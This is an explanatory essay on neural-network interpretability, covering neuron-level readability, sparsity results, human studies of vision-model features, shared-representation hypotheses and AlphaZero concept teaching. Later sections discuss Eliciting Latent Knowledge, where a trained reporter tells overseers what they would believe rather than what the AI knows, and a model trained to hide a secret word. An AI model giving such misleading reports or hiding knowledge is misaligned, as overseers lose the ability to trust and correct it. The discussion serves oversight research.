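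*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) describes a way to build such contrasts into the labelling of vision neurons. For each image that strongly activates a neuron, the method finds a similar image that activates it only weakly. It then gives both sets to a vision-language model, which describes what appears only in the first. For neuron 4e:55, "cats and cars" would no longer be an acceptable answer if the second set contained round-faced cats and side views of cars.

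*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and the other authors took this to mean that the network had stored "car" in an arbitrary place, for later layers to recover. Cammarata now argues that nothing in the network uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same shape. 雷峰网 reports a new interpretation, in which the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. Dogs greatly outnumbered cars in the training images, so a casual check would have seemed to confirm the label "dogs", just as it did "animal" for the neuron that stood for pets.

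### Neurons that grow outward

Cammarata says the main source of the remaining jumble is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one job, extends it to a related one, and then extends that in turn. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy", which contains them, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated.

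雷峰网 gives a more extreme example from image models. A neuron that responds to rapeseed flowers might also come to respond to other yellow things because of their colour, to other round things because of their shape, to dogs because some are pictured in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

Recursive generalisation and superposition lead to different predictions about a network that has too few neurons. If superposition is right, its neurons should start to combine unrelated things. Cammarata tested this by cutting an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. As 雷峰网 reports, all ten neurons were readable, and each covered more. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a different angle.

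This evidence is narrow, because curves are perhaps the easiest thing to merge, since neighbouring angles look alike. In a second experiment, which covers the whole network, Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 that differed 300-fold in size and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where the larger ones had several neurons for particular cars. The improvements to InceptionV1 came from later architectures and added no neurons or training data, yet they raised the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to between 99% and 100%.

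The tiny network that represented 400 features with 30 neurons shows that superposition can happen. But its features were artificial and belonged to no broader categories, whereas real cars resemble one another. The two results are therefore compatible, and it is still unclear which of them large language models resemble more.

Cammarata's size experiment looks much like feature splitting in SAEs, except that the breadth of a neuron is a property of the model itself. If a small network has one neuron for all cars, no correct description of that neuron can be more specific than "cars". 雷峰网 also reports that Cammarata found SAE features to respond several times more broadly than the original neurons, but that comparison must depend on the size of the dictionary.

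### What the 90% counts

In many current language models, a neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative. It is the product of two numbers:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the layer, and $g$ and $u$ are lists of weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor determines the sign. The neuron then adds $a(x)\,w$ to the residual stream, the running total that the layers pass along. Since $w$ is a fixed vector, positive and negative firings push the model in opposite directions. Cammarata calls the two sides of a neuron its poles.

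Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These are shares of poles rather than neurons, since a neuron can have one job at each pole, as with V shapes and round shapes. If the two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

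Cammarata acknowledges that the figures also depend on what counts as a single job. A neuron for the Titanic fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, and one for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with him. Whether these neurons have one job or several depends on how weak an activation the researcher counts. Tools also introduce errors. The Titanic neuron seemed to have some unrelated jobs, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the text before each firing. In the small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations.

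Cammarata kept the 90% figure because early reviewers felt lost without a number, and asks readers to treat it as a rough guide. It can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023, because the two figures come from different models and different measures. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the field has not agreed on how to score an explanation, and that authors often choose a measure without justifying it.

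### Predicting what a neuron will do

The companion paper has firmer evidence. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

They first measured how many neurons matter at any moment. On each token, they kept only the strongest activations in each layer's chosen experts (320 of 4,096, as inneratom-ai explains) and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2.0, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token would have fallen from about 13.5% to 12.8%.

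This test doesn't involve descriptions, but its result affects how good they need to be. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range, and that strong activations are also the easiest to describe precisely. So a description of the Titanic neuron could leave out steam engines without much harm. But the loss is an average over all tokens, so it would hardly change if a weak activation mattered on only one token in 100,000, even though an overseer might care a great deal about that token.

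Tigges and colleagues then asked how many different things each neuron does. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, and grouped its firings into "modes" by their role in the computation. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were polysemantic. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for "tornado", possibly because both words end in "-ado".

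Modes define a neuron's "job" better than resemblance between texts does, because the model processes the firings in one mode similarly. But modes can be easy to miss. If one strong firing in 100 belonged to the rare mode, a test with 20 firing passages would include no examples of that mode about 82% of the time, and the description "Colorado" would then look complete.

AI agents wrote the descriptions after experimenting on the neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested them in three ways. The first was a detection test against random text, which a judge model got right 95% of the time. Random text makes the test easy, as the "law" example showed. Few random passages mention Utah or skiing in the Rockies, so a description as broad as "the American West" might score nearly as well as "Colorado".

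The second test was a simulation with consequences for the model. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse. They then replaced its output with the values that the judge had predicted from the description and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The score amounts to

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{sim}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{best}}}$$

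where $L_{\text{off}}$ is the loss with the neuron off, $L_{\text{sim}}$ is the loss with simulated values, and $L_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest loss that the repair could reach. The result was 73%. With invented numbers, if switching the neuron off raised the loss to 2.010 and the best repair brought it down to 2.002, the simulated values would bring it to about 2.004.

This is better evidence of distinctness than the 95%. A judge that worked from "the American West" would also switch the neuron on for Utah, which would wrongly push the model towards Colorado and lower the score. Mistakes that don't change the predictions don't lower the score, which is reasonable if the reader wants to know what the model will do. However, the 73% applies only where the neuron is strongly active, so it may be weak evidence about passages that merely resemble those that usually activate it.

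The third test used the descriptions as a guide for writing new text, and some of this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A vague description would be a poor guide, because the writer has to work out what the neuron responds to most strongly. But success on this test doesn't show the full range of what the neuron responds to. Someone could write a sentence about Colorado that strongly activates a neuron without learning how it responds to tornadoes.

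None of these three figures comes from a comparison with similar passages that do not activate the neuron. That comparison would show most directly whether the descriptions are distinct.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation is most useful when it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, since interpretability is meant to catch surprising behaviour. The post suggests testing on gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, system prompts, and patterns that the model can only learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation should tell a person more than reading the prompt would, so labelling a neuron "Colorado" is not enough if it fires on a question about Colorado.

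### How many neurons a reader would need

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. inneratom-ai tested 23 models, 17 dense (without experts) and six mixture-of-experts, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four dense families, including Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed per token fell as models grew, while the number needed rose.

| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
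|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading ten-word descriptions of the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token would take about 190 hours at 250 words a minute, compared with about nine hours for the smallest model. So even if every description were perfectly distinct, a person could not follow a large model by reading them all.

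Fewer neurons may be enough for a particular question. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. In another task, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the separate steps, and changing them changed the answer. Because these tasks have known steps, the relevant neurons are easier to recognise than they would be for an overseer looking for an unknown problem.

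The Qwen3.6 result is also less impressive than it looks, because Tigges and colleagues left the model's shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons once that expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss, which is still sparse.

The router also matters. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons inside experts are much less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and that a router sends each expert only a restricted, related set of tokens. But Cammarata found the two kinds of model roughly similar. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens the router sends them. In two models, grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent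 selectivity came from grouping the tokens. In such a model, a neuron's description may be distinct only to a reader who also knows which tokens its expert receives. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

### The objections to the essay

The essay drew a strong reaction when it appeared in October. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, relays objections from three researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood, and objects that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think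 it changes the big picture much.

Potts made the objection before the companion paper came out. The first half of the objection is weaker now, because Tigges and colleagues have shown that descriptions of neurons can predict a good deal about one real model.

Hilton's objection still stands. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right despite the apparent contradiction, because knowing what each part responds to is different from knowing how the parts produce an answer. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs on one token form about 41 billion pairs, and a description of each neuron doesn't show which of these pairs matter. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata accepts part of the objection. He says some people have taken the claims too far, the news is not a full solution, and how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

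Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that neurons probably don't use superposition, even in a network near its full capacity, but expects something like it in the residual stream. She argues that compressing features everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more. As evidence, she cites a method for taking networks apart that found fewer working components in the neuron layers than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, a reader could understand each neuron and still have trouble following what passes between them.

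### Reading a neuron by what it adds

Most descriptions of neurons cover when they fire. Shone and Dunlap also look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. This is simpler in one respect, because the contribution is always a multiple of the same vector $w$, while the texts that activate the neuron can vary endlessly.

Their "John" neuron, number 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, a password cracker and a Gospel. But in both cases the gate is open and the output is negative, so the neuron adds $-w$, which pushes the model towards "John". The automated description leaves out the name, so a reader who relied on it would miss what the two cases have in common.

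"Adds John" applies to any John, so it is a general description, but it isn't vague, because it excludes every other name. Neither the description nor the neuron specifies which John is meant, so the model must get that information elsewhere. The description also doesn't cover when the neuron will fire, so the reader needs the other kind of description as well.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the same vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so a reader need not relearn what it means at each layer. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although these neurons generally stood for related concepts.

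In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether readings like these are good enough to act on. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons from their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and the concepts they add. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The readings are therefore informative enough to pick out a useful neuron, but the texts that activate it often differ from those the user wants to detect. The study does not show how well a person would choose neurons.

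### One main job or a broad heading

Cammarata's best examples are distinct explanations. "V shapes" and "Colorado" let a reader predict which cases will activate a neuron, including cases the reader has never seen. The offshoots are harder to predict. Someone who knows the route from rapeseed to broccoli can make sense of the broccoli, but wouldn't have predicted it from the route. The neuron could as easily have grown from yellow things to lemons or taxis. If it could have taken five plausible directions at each of four steps, there would be 625 possible endings, and a similar story would make any of them seem natural. An explanation that fits hundreds of other endings as well as it fits the actual one is vague by the definition used here.

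Cammarata watched neurons grow during training and saw the pattern everywhere, which is evidence that the stories are more than hindsight and that the groupings are not arbitrary. Cammarata considers why things share a neuron more important than how many things share it, though both matter to an overseer. Knowing that a neuron's firings are related in some way is reassuring, but the overseer still can't predict from this whether the next contract will activate the neuron.

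Plausible explanations are also easy to produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) describes a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent signs that it was responding to the people's emotions. The paper reports that several interpretability methods can similarly produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines, which are a sensible control. Another control, for the 90% figure, would be to show the same raters neurons from an untrained network and count how many seem to have one main job.

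The better test of an offshoot is to write the description first, then look for similar cases that should not activate the neuron. For the "diy" neuron, these might be passages about home repair that never use the phrase, or passages in which people build something themselves but call it something else. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim, and its result will be much more informative if the raters see passages like these.

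## Whether stronger models' features are harder for people to read

V shapes and Colorado are easy to describe because people already have both ideas. In 2019, Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, suggested that features would stay this familiar only up to a point as models grew stronger. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (2019) described this conjecture as a curve of readability against model strength, and Olah confirmed that the description was fairly accurate.

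The interpretability curve starts high, because people can easily read the coefficients of a simple statistical model such as a linear regression. It then dips, because somewhat larger models lack the capacity to represent the full concepts they need and rely on confused ones instead. It rises again as models get stronger. For example, Olah had found InceptionV1 more interpretable than AlexNet, an older and weaker image model. Olah expected the rise to continue until models reached about human-level performance, after which their concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien to people.

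A crisp but alien concept separates cases cleanly inside the model, but no common phrase separates the same cases. For someone who has never distinguished acceleration from speed, the nearest familiar phrase for an acceleration feature is "moving fast". That phrase fits a train travelling at a steady 300 km/h, which doesn't activate the feature, and misses a car pulling away from traffic lights, which does. "How quickly the speed is changing" would work because it builds the missing concept from ones the person already has. It is more worrying if nobody can build the concept this way in a sentence or two.

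Olah expected stronger models' concepts to take more and more effort to understand, which leaves open the possibility of teaching them to people. Hubinger suspects that the curve of readability against model strength falls at the end only because it is drawn for a human reader. With an "amplified" overseer, roughly a person with AI help, readability might keep rising or level off.

### Nine image models and a choice between two pictures

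In a large experiment on people, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found no sign that scaling up image models makes their features easier to read. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* compared nine models, ranging from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1) to 89 million. They had reason to expect improvement, because models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and larger models have more room to give each concept its own unit.

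Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. They chose correctly about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but none was easier to read than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder. The new images came from the extremes of each unit's range, and scores fell sharply when the researchers used less extreme ones.

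This seems to contradict Cammarata, who found that newer design features made InceptionV1's last layer readable. But Cammarata is an expert who used improved tools, while these participants were crowd workers who were given 18 pictures and no description.

The test also let participants choose correctly by elimination, because it offered only two options. Someone who can see that a unit has nothing to do with corn will reject the picture of corn without knowing what the unit does detect. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps by replacing the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Random guessing would then score 50%, but people scored 60.0% on one of the nine models, ResNet-50, and 53.6% on another, ViT-B/32.

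In the original study, ResNet-50 looked more readable than ViT-B/32, at 83% against 80%. When Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, the order reverses, with ViT-B/32 ahead by 27 points to 23. But ViT-B/32 also had a lower baseline, and both models gained a little under 60% of the distance from their baseline to 100%. The safest conclusion is that the old test can't rank these two models.

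### Six vision transformers and 377 readers

Colin and colleagues therefore designed a test that people could not solve by elimination. They compared six vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, much as a language model processes tokens. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from images with human labels. The other four were foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

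The researchers trained an SAE on each model. For each of 559 images from different categories, they chose the three features that mattered most to the model's classification, so the test concentrated on features the models rely on. This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering between 500 and 1,300 different features.

Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people online and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their quality checks. For each feature, participants saw one synthetic picture and nine real images that strongly activate it, with heatmaps showing where it fires in the real images. Some participants then clicked on the part of a new image where they thought the feature would fire. Others wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

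Scoring a click takes some care, because some features fire on one small spot and others on half the image. Let $p$ be the share of the image where the feature fires no more strongly than at the click, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the feature's average strength on that image. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

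If $p_\mu$ is 0.7, a click that beats 85% of the image scores 0.75, and one that beats 35% scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues call 0.5 chance, but random clicking would average only 0.40 in this example. It would average 0.30 if $p_\mu$ were 0.9, which means more concentrated firing. Random clicking therefore scores lower on features that fire in one spot, which matters for a later result.

The researchers also scored the written descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description matches the parts of the images where the feature fires most, as scored by a model that compares text with pictures. Mismatched descriptions have an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The table gives the results, with click scores out of 100.

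| Model | Training | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

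All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, which is about the same size, on all three measures of understanding. SigLIP's plausibility score is 0.063 above the mismatched level, about a quarter less than ViT-B's margin of 0.083, even though the models' raw plausibility scores look close. Size alone doesn't seem to explain this, since people located ViT-B's features better than those of the smaller ViT-S.

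The last column is the most troubling for an overseer, because people felt most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located least accurately and agreed on least. A person who misreads such a feature may not realize it.

Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's readability has little to do with its ability. They correlated the three measures of understanding with performance on three vision tasks, and none of the nine correlations was statistically significant. But with only six models, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be significant. All six correlations for classifying images and for dividing them into regions were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. The correlations for the third task, working out which parts of an image belong to the same object, were close to zero. The data are therefore compatible both with no relationship and with a fairly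 strong tendency for more capable models to be harder to read.

### Broad groupings that people don't share

Two other properties did track readability. The first is locality, or how concentrated a feature's firing is. Colin and colleagues measure it as

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels, $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is the sum of the firing strengths and $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. On an image of 100 pixels, a feature that fires equally on four of them gets 0.89, one that fires on 25 gets 0.56, and one that fires on all of them gets 0. Across the six models, locality had a correlation of 0.91 with click scores and 0.99 with plausibility. The click scale can't easily explain this, since random clicking scores lower on concentrated features.

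When a feature fires on one part of an image, people can point to that part. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on the clicking task, although people's descriptions of its features were hardly more plausible. DINOv3 is also among the most capable of the six models, so making features readable may not require giving up much performance.

However, a feature can fire widely and still be easy for people to understand. A feature for photographs taken at night would fire across the whole image, so nobody would know where to click, but anyone could describe it. The written descriptions partly answer this objection because they rank the models in much the same order, and the plausibility results held when the researchers scored whole images.

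The second property is how well a model agrees with people about broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. This agreement had a correlation of about 0.85 with readability on one standard set of human judgements, but the correlation was weaker and not significant on another. Agreement about fine similarity, such as how alike two species of butterfly look, had no clear relationship with readability. Vision models match people well on fine similarity, but their agreement on broad categories is lower and varies more. If this result holds for more models, people have trouble with general features because models form broad groups differently from how people do.

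Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may owe some of their performance to "superhuman" features, which work well but which people can't easily understand. That would fit Olah's conjecture. But a feature can also be unreadable because the SAE produced an entry with no coherent pattern, and the two kinds of unreadable feature are hard to tell apart in a session of 10 to 13 minutes. If people got better at predicting a feature after practice with feedback, the concept would at least be learnable. Researchers could try this with chess experts.

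### Reasons to expect shared concepts

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, from 2021, gives a reason for optimism about reading stronger models' features. The air in a room contains a huge number of molecules, but a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, capture almost everything about them that matters in the next room an hour later. Wentworth proposes that most of the world can be summarized this way, that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that a wide range of minds will arrive at them too. If so, a strong model's general features should mostly correspond to things people can name.

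In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Chan, Lang and Jenner object that the hypothesis has had little experimental testing, and that its mathematical results describe what good summaries would be like but don't show that trained networks will use them. Another difficulty is that a good summary depends on what someone wants to predict. Temperature and pressure are enough for a person deciding whether to open a window, but a model that predicts turbulence a millisecond ahead could use other summaries that nobody has needed to name. Even if Wentworth is right about every concept that people have, a model could have additional ones.

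Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. Gyges explains in *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that different AI models tend to represent the same things in the same way, and do so more as they improve, apparently because they are all representing the same reality. Huh and colleagues tested whether two models agree on which items are most alike. Agreement between language models and image models rose with the language models' ability, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they acknowledged that it was unclear whether this counts as strong alignment. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) objected in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common measures of similarity rise as networks get larger, even without any real convergence. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent overall convergence disappeared, though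 models still agreed about which items are close neighbours.

In November, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, tried a more demanding test, which is whether one language model can use another's activations. Given "The capital of Germany is", a model answers "Berlin". The researchers took a second model's activation for the word "France", converted it, and put it in place of the first model's activation for "Germany". If the answer changed to "Paris", the transfer had worked. The conversion is

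$$\hat{z}_B = \mu_B + s\,R\,(z_A - \mu_A)$$

Here $z_A$ is the activation from the donor model, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two models' average activations, $R$ is a rotation and $s$ is a single number that adjusts the scale. A rotation turns the whole set of activations without changing how they are arranged relative to one another, so it works only if the two models already place countries, authors and so on in a similar pattern.

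The transfer worked 41% of the time in the median pair of models. Swapping in the model's own activation for "France" worked 55% of the time, and random or scrambled rotations never worked more than 2.2% of the time. Transfer from a larger model to a smaller one also worked. It succeeded 38% of the time from a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters to one with 1.5 billion, compared with 63% for the smaller model's own activations.

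Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, treats this as confirmation of the whole hypothesis and argues that it casts doubt on fears of AI improving itself without limit. The experiment is much narrower than the hypothesis. It covered 16 kinds of fact, such as capitals and authors, and for each pair of models it used only facts that both could recall. In a separate experiment, converted activations helped models recall 18% of the facts that they already stored but couldn't produce by themselves. Neither experiment shows what happens when the donor model has a concept that the receiving model lacks, which is the situation an overseer would be in if Olah is right.

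### A weaker model as the reader

A few days after Cheng and colleagues published, tsogt argued in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* that the Platonic hypothesis is correct, that weaker models can therefore interpret larger ones, and that it is time to automate interpretability. The post opens with the party game Person Do Thing, in which a player has about two minutes and only 33 permitted words to get a partner to guess a secret word.

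The small vocabulary isn't much of an obstacle, since four words chosen from 33 allow about 1.2 million clues, and ten words allow more than a thousand trillion. A player can hint at "intuition" by describing a person who does something fast and well without thinking. The game measures whether the guesser names the secret, which depends on the guesser already having the concept. The secrets are typically familiar things like chocolate, salt and the sun, so a correct guess is good evidence that the clue distinguishes one familiar idea from thousands of others. But someone who had never encountered the idea of promissory estoppel couldn't name it, however many of the permitted words the clue used.

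A weaker model's success would also be limited evidence about people, because models and people can find different tasks hard. *Do You Get the Hint?* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2025) tested language models on Concept, a board game about guessing words from clues. People succeed more than 90% of the time, while none of the models exceeded 40%. The models had trouble working out what the other players meant by their clues, and they often stuck with a first guess as more clues came in. Today's models are much stronger and may well do better. In 2024, GPT-4 was already beating people by a wide margin in a different game, where the player asks questions to identify something.

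Another problem with feature descriptions is that even a weak model has been trained on a wide range of text, so it can apply specialist terms that many people can't. Cheng and colleagues' result makes this worse in a way, because it suggests that models have things in common that they can share without words. The obvious check is to give people and a weaker model the same descriptions, have both predict when the features fire, and see whether they get the same features wrong.

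A weaker model could still be useful if it does the overseeing itself, much as Hubinger suggests. It could read millions of feature descriptions and report only the ones that matter. A human overseer would then have to decide whether to believe the report.

### Telling people what they would believe anyway

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the main difficulty with such reports in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal model of the vault includes the theft, but people see only the footage, which looks fine.

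To find out what the AI knows, its developers train a second system, a reporter, to read the AI's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can only train it on questions that people can answer. Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. One translates what the AI knows into human terms, and the other reports what a person watching the footage would believe. They give the same answers whenever people are right, so training can't distinguish between them. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, which is when developers most need an accurate answer.

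Mistakes in the training data make this worse. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 examples, the reporter that imitates human belief can match all 10,000 labels, while the honest translator matches only 9,900, so training favours the imitator.

The problem is worse if the AI's concepts are alien to people. If its model of the world contains something close to "diamond", translation may be simple. If it represents the vault in terms that nobody recognises, the translator has to learn a complicated conversion, while the imitator only needs a good model of people. Training often finds the simpler solution first, which in this case is the imitator. So if Olah is right, honest translation may become harder as people come to depend on it.

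This also affects feature descriptions, because an explainer trained on people's ratings would learn to write what someone would guess from the strongest examples. With DINOv2, people were confident in guesses that were often poor, so they would presumably have rated such descriptions highly. Detection and simulation tests are less vulnerable to this because a computer can record when a feature fires, but they check only whether a description predicts that firing. If every recorded theft also made the footage flicker, "flickering footage" would pass as a description of a feature that represents a stolen diamond.

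Some experiments recover knowledge that a model doesn't state. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a language model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. The researchers recovered the word with interpretability methods, and they suggest using similar set-ups for more complex cases, such as hidden objectives. They knew the secret in advance, so they could tell a correct answer from one that was only plausible, and the secret was an ordinary word that any reader would recognise. An experiment closer to the vault example would use a secret fact from a specialist field. People outside that field would judge the answers, and specialists would check how often they were fooled.

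## Teaching chess grandmasters concepts found in AlphaZero

If a strong model has concepts that people lack, one remedy is to teach people those concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with four of the world's best chess players. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and taught each one through example positions, without a description or label.

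### Why chess makes a good test

AlphaZero plays far better than any person, so its play may well rely on ideas that grandmasters don't know. It trained without human games, so those ideas can't have come from people. Players have studied chess for centuries and written down what they learned, which makes it easier to judge whether an idea is new. A strong program can also check whether a surprising move is good, whereas surprising legal advice might take years to prove right or wrong.

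Although AlphaZero learned chess on its own, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts correspond closely to patterns in its activations. A search for new concepts therefore has to filter out many familiar ones. But the overlap may shrink deeper in a network. In a different chess model, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, could read human concepts from the early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from the deeper layers with only 50% to 65%.

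### Finding a concept by comparing lines of play

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who is winning. Its search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and choose the line it rates best. Schut and colleagues were looking for concepts that motivate a plan lasting several moves, so they compared the chosen line with worse lines from the same search. For example, if a plan is meant to make the pieces more active, activity should be higher along the chosen line.

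They represent a concept as a vector $v$ with one weight for each number in the activation at a particular layer. A position shows the concept to the degree $v \cdot z$, where $z$ is the activation for that position. To find $v$, they solve this problem:

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\ j \le \tilde{T}$$

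Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation after $t$ moves along the chosen line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ is the activation at the same depth along a worse line that branches off at move $j$. $T$ is the length of the lines, and $\tilde{T}$ is usually $T - 5$, so that even the last branch continues for several moves. $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, as the sparsity penalty does in an SAE. The inequality is reversed for plans meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece.

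Suppose an activation had only three numbers, and the two lines gave these values:

| Depth | Chosen line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, −1) |
| 2 | (3, 0, 2) | (1, 2, 1) | (2, −2, 1) |

The first number is higher along the chosen line both times. The second and third each rise once and fall once, so the cheapest solution puts all its weight on the first number. (Strictly, a vector of zeros satisfies the published inequalities and costs nothing, so a working version has to rule it out, perhaps by requiring a minimum gap.)

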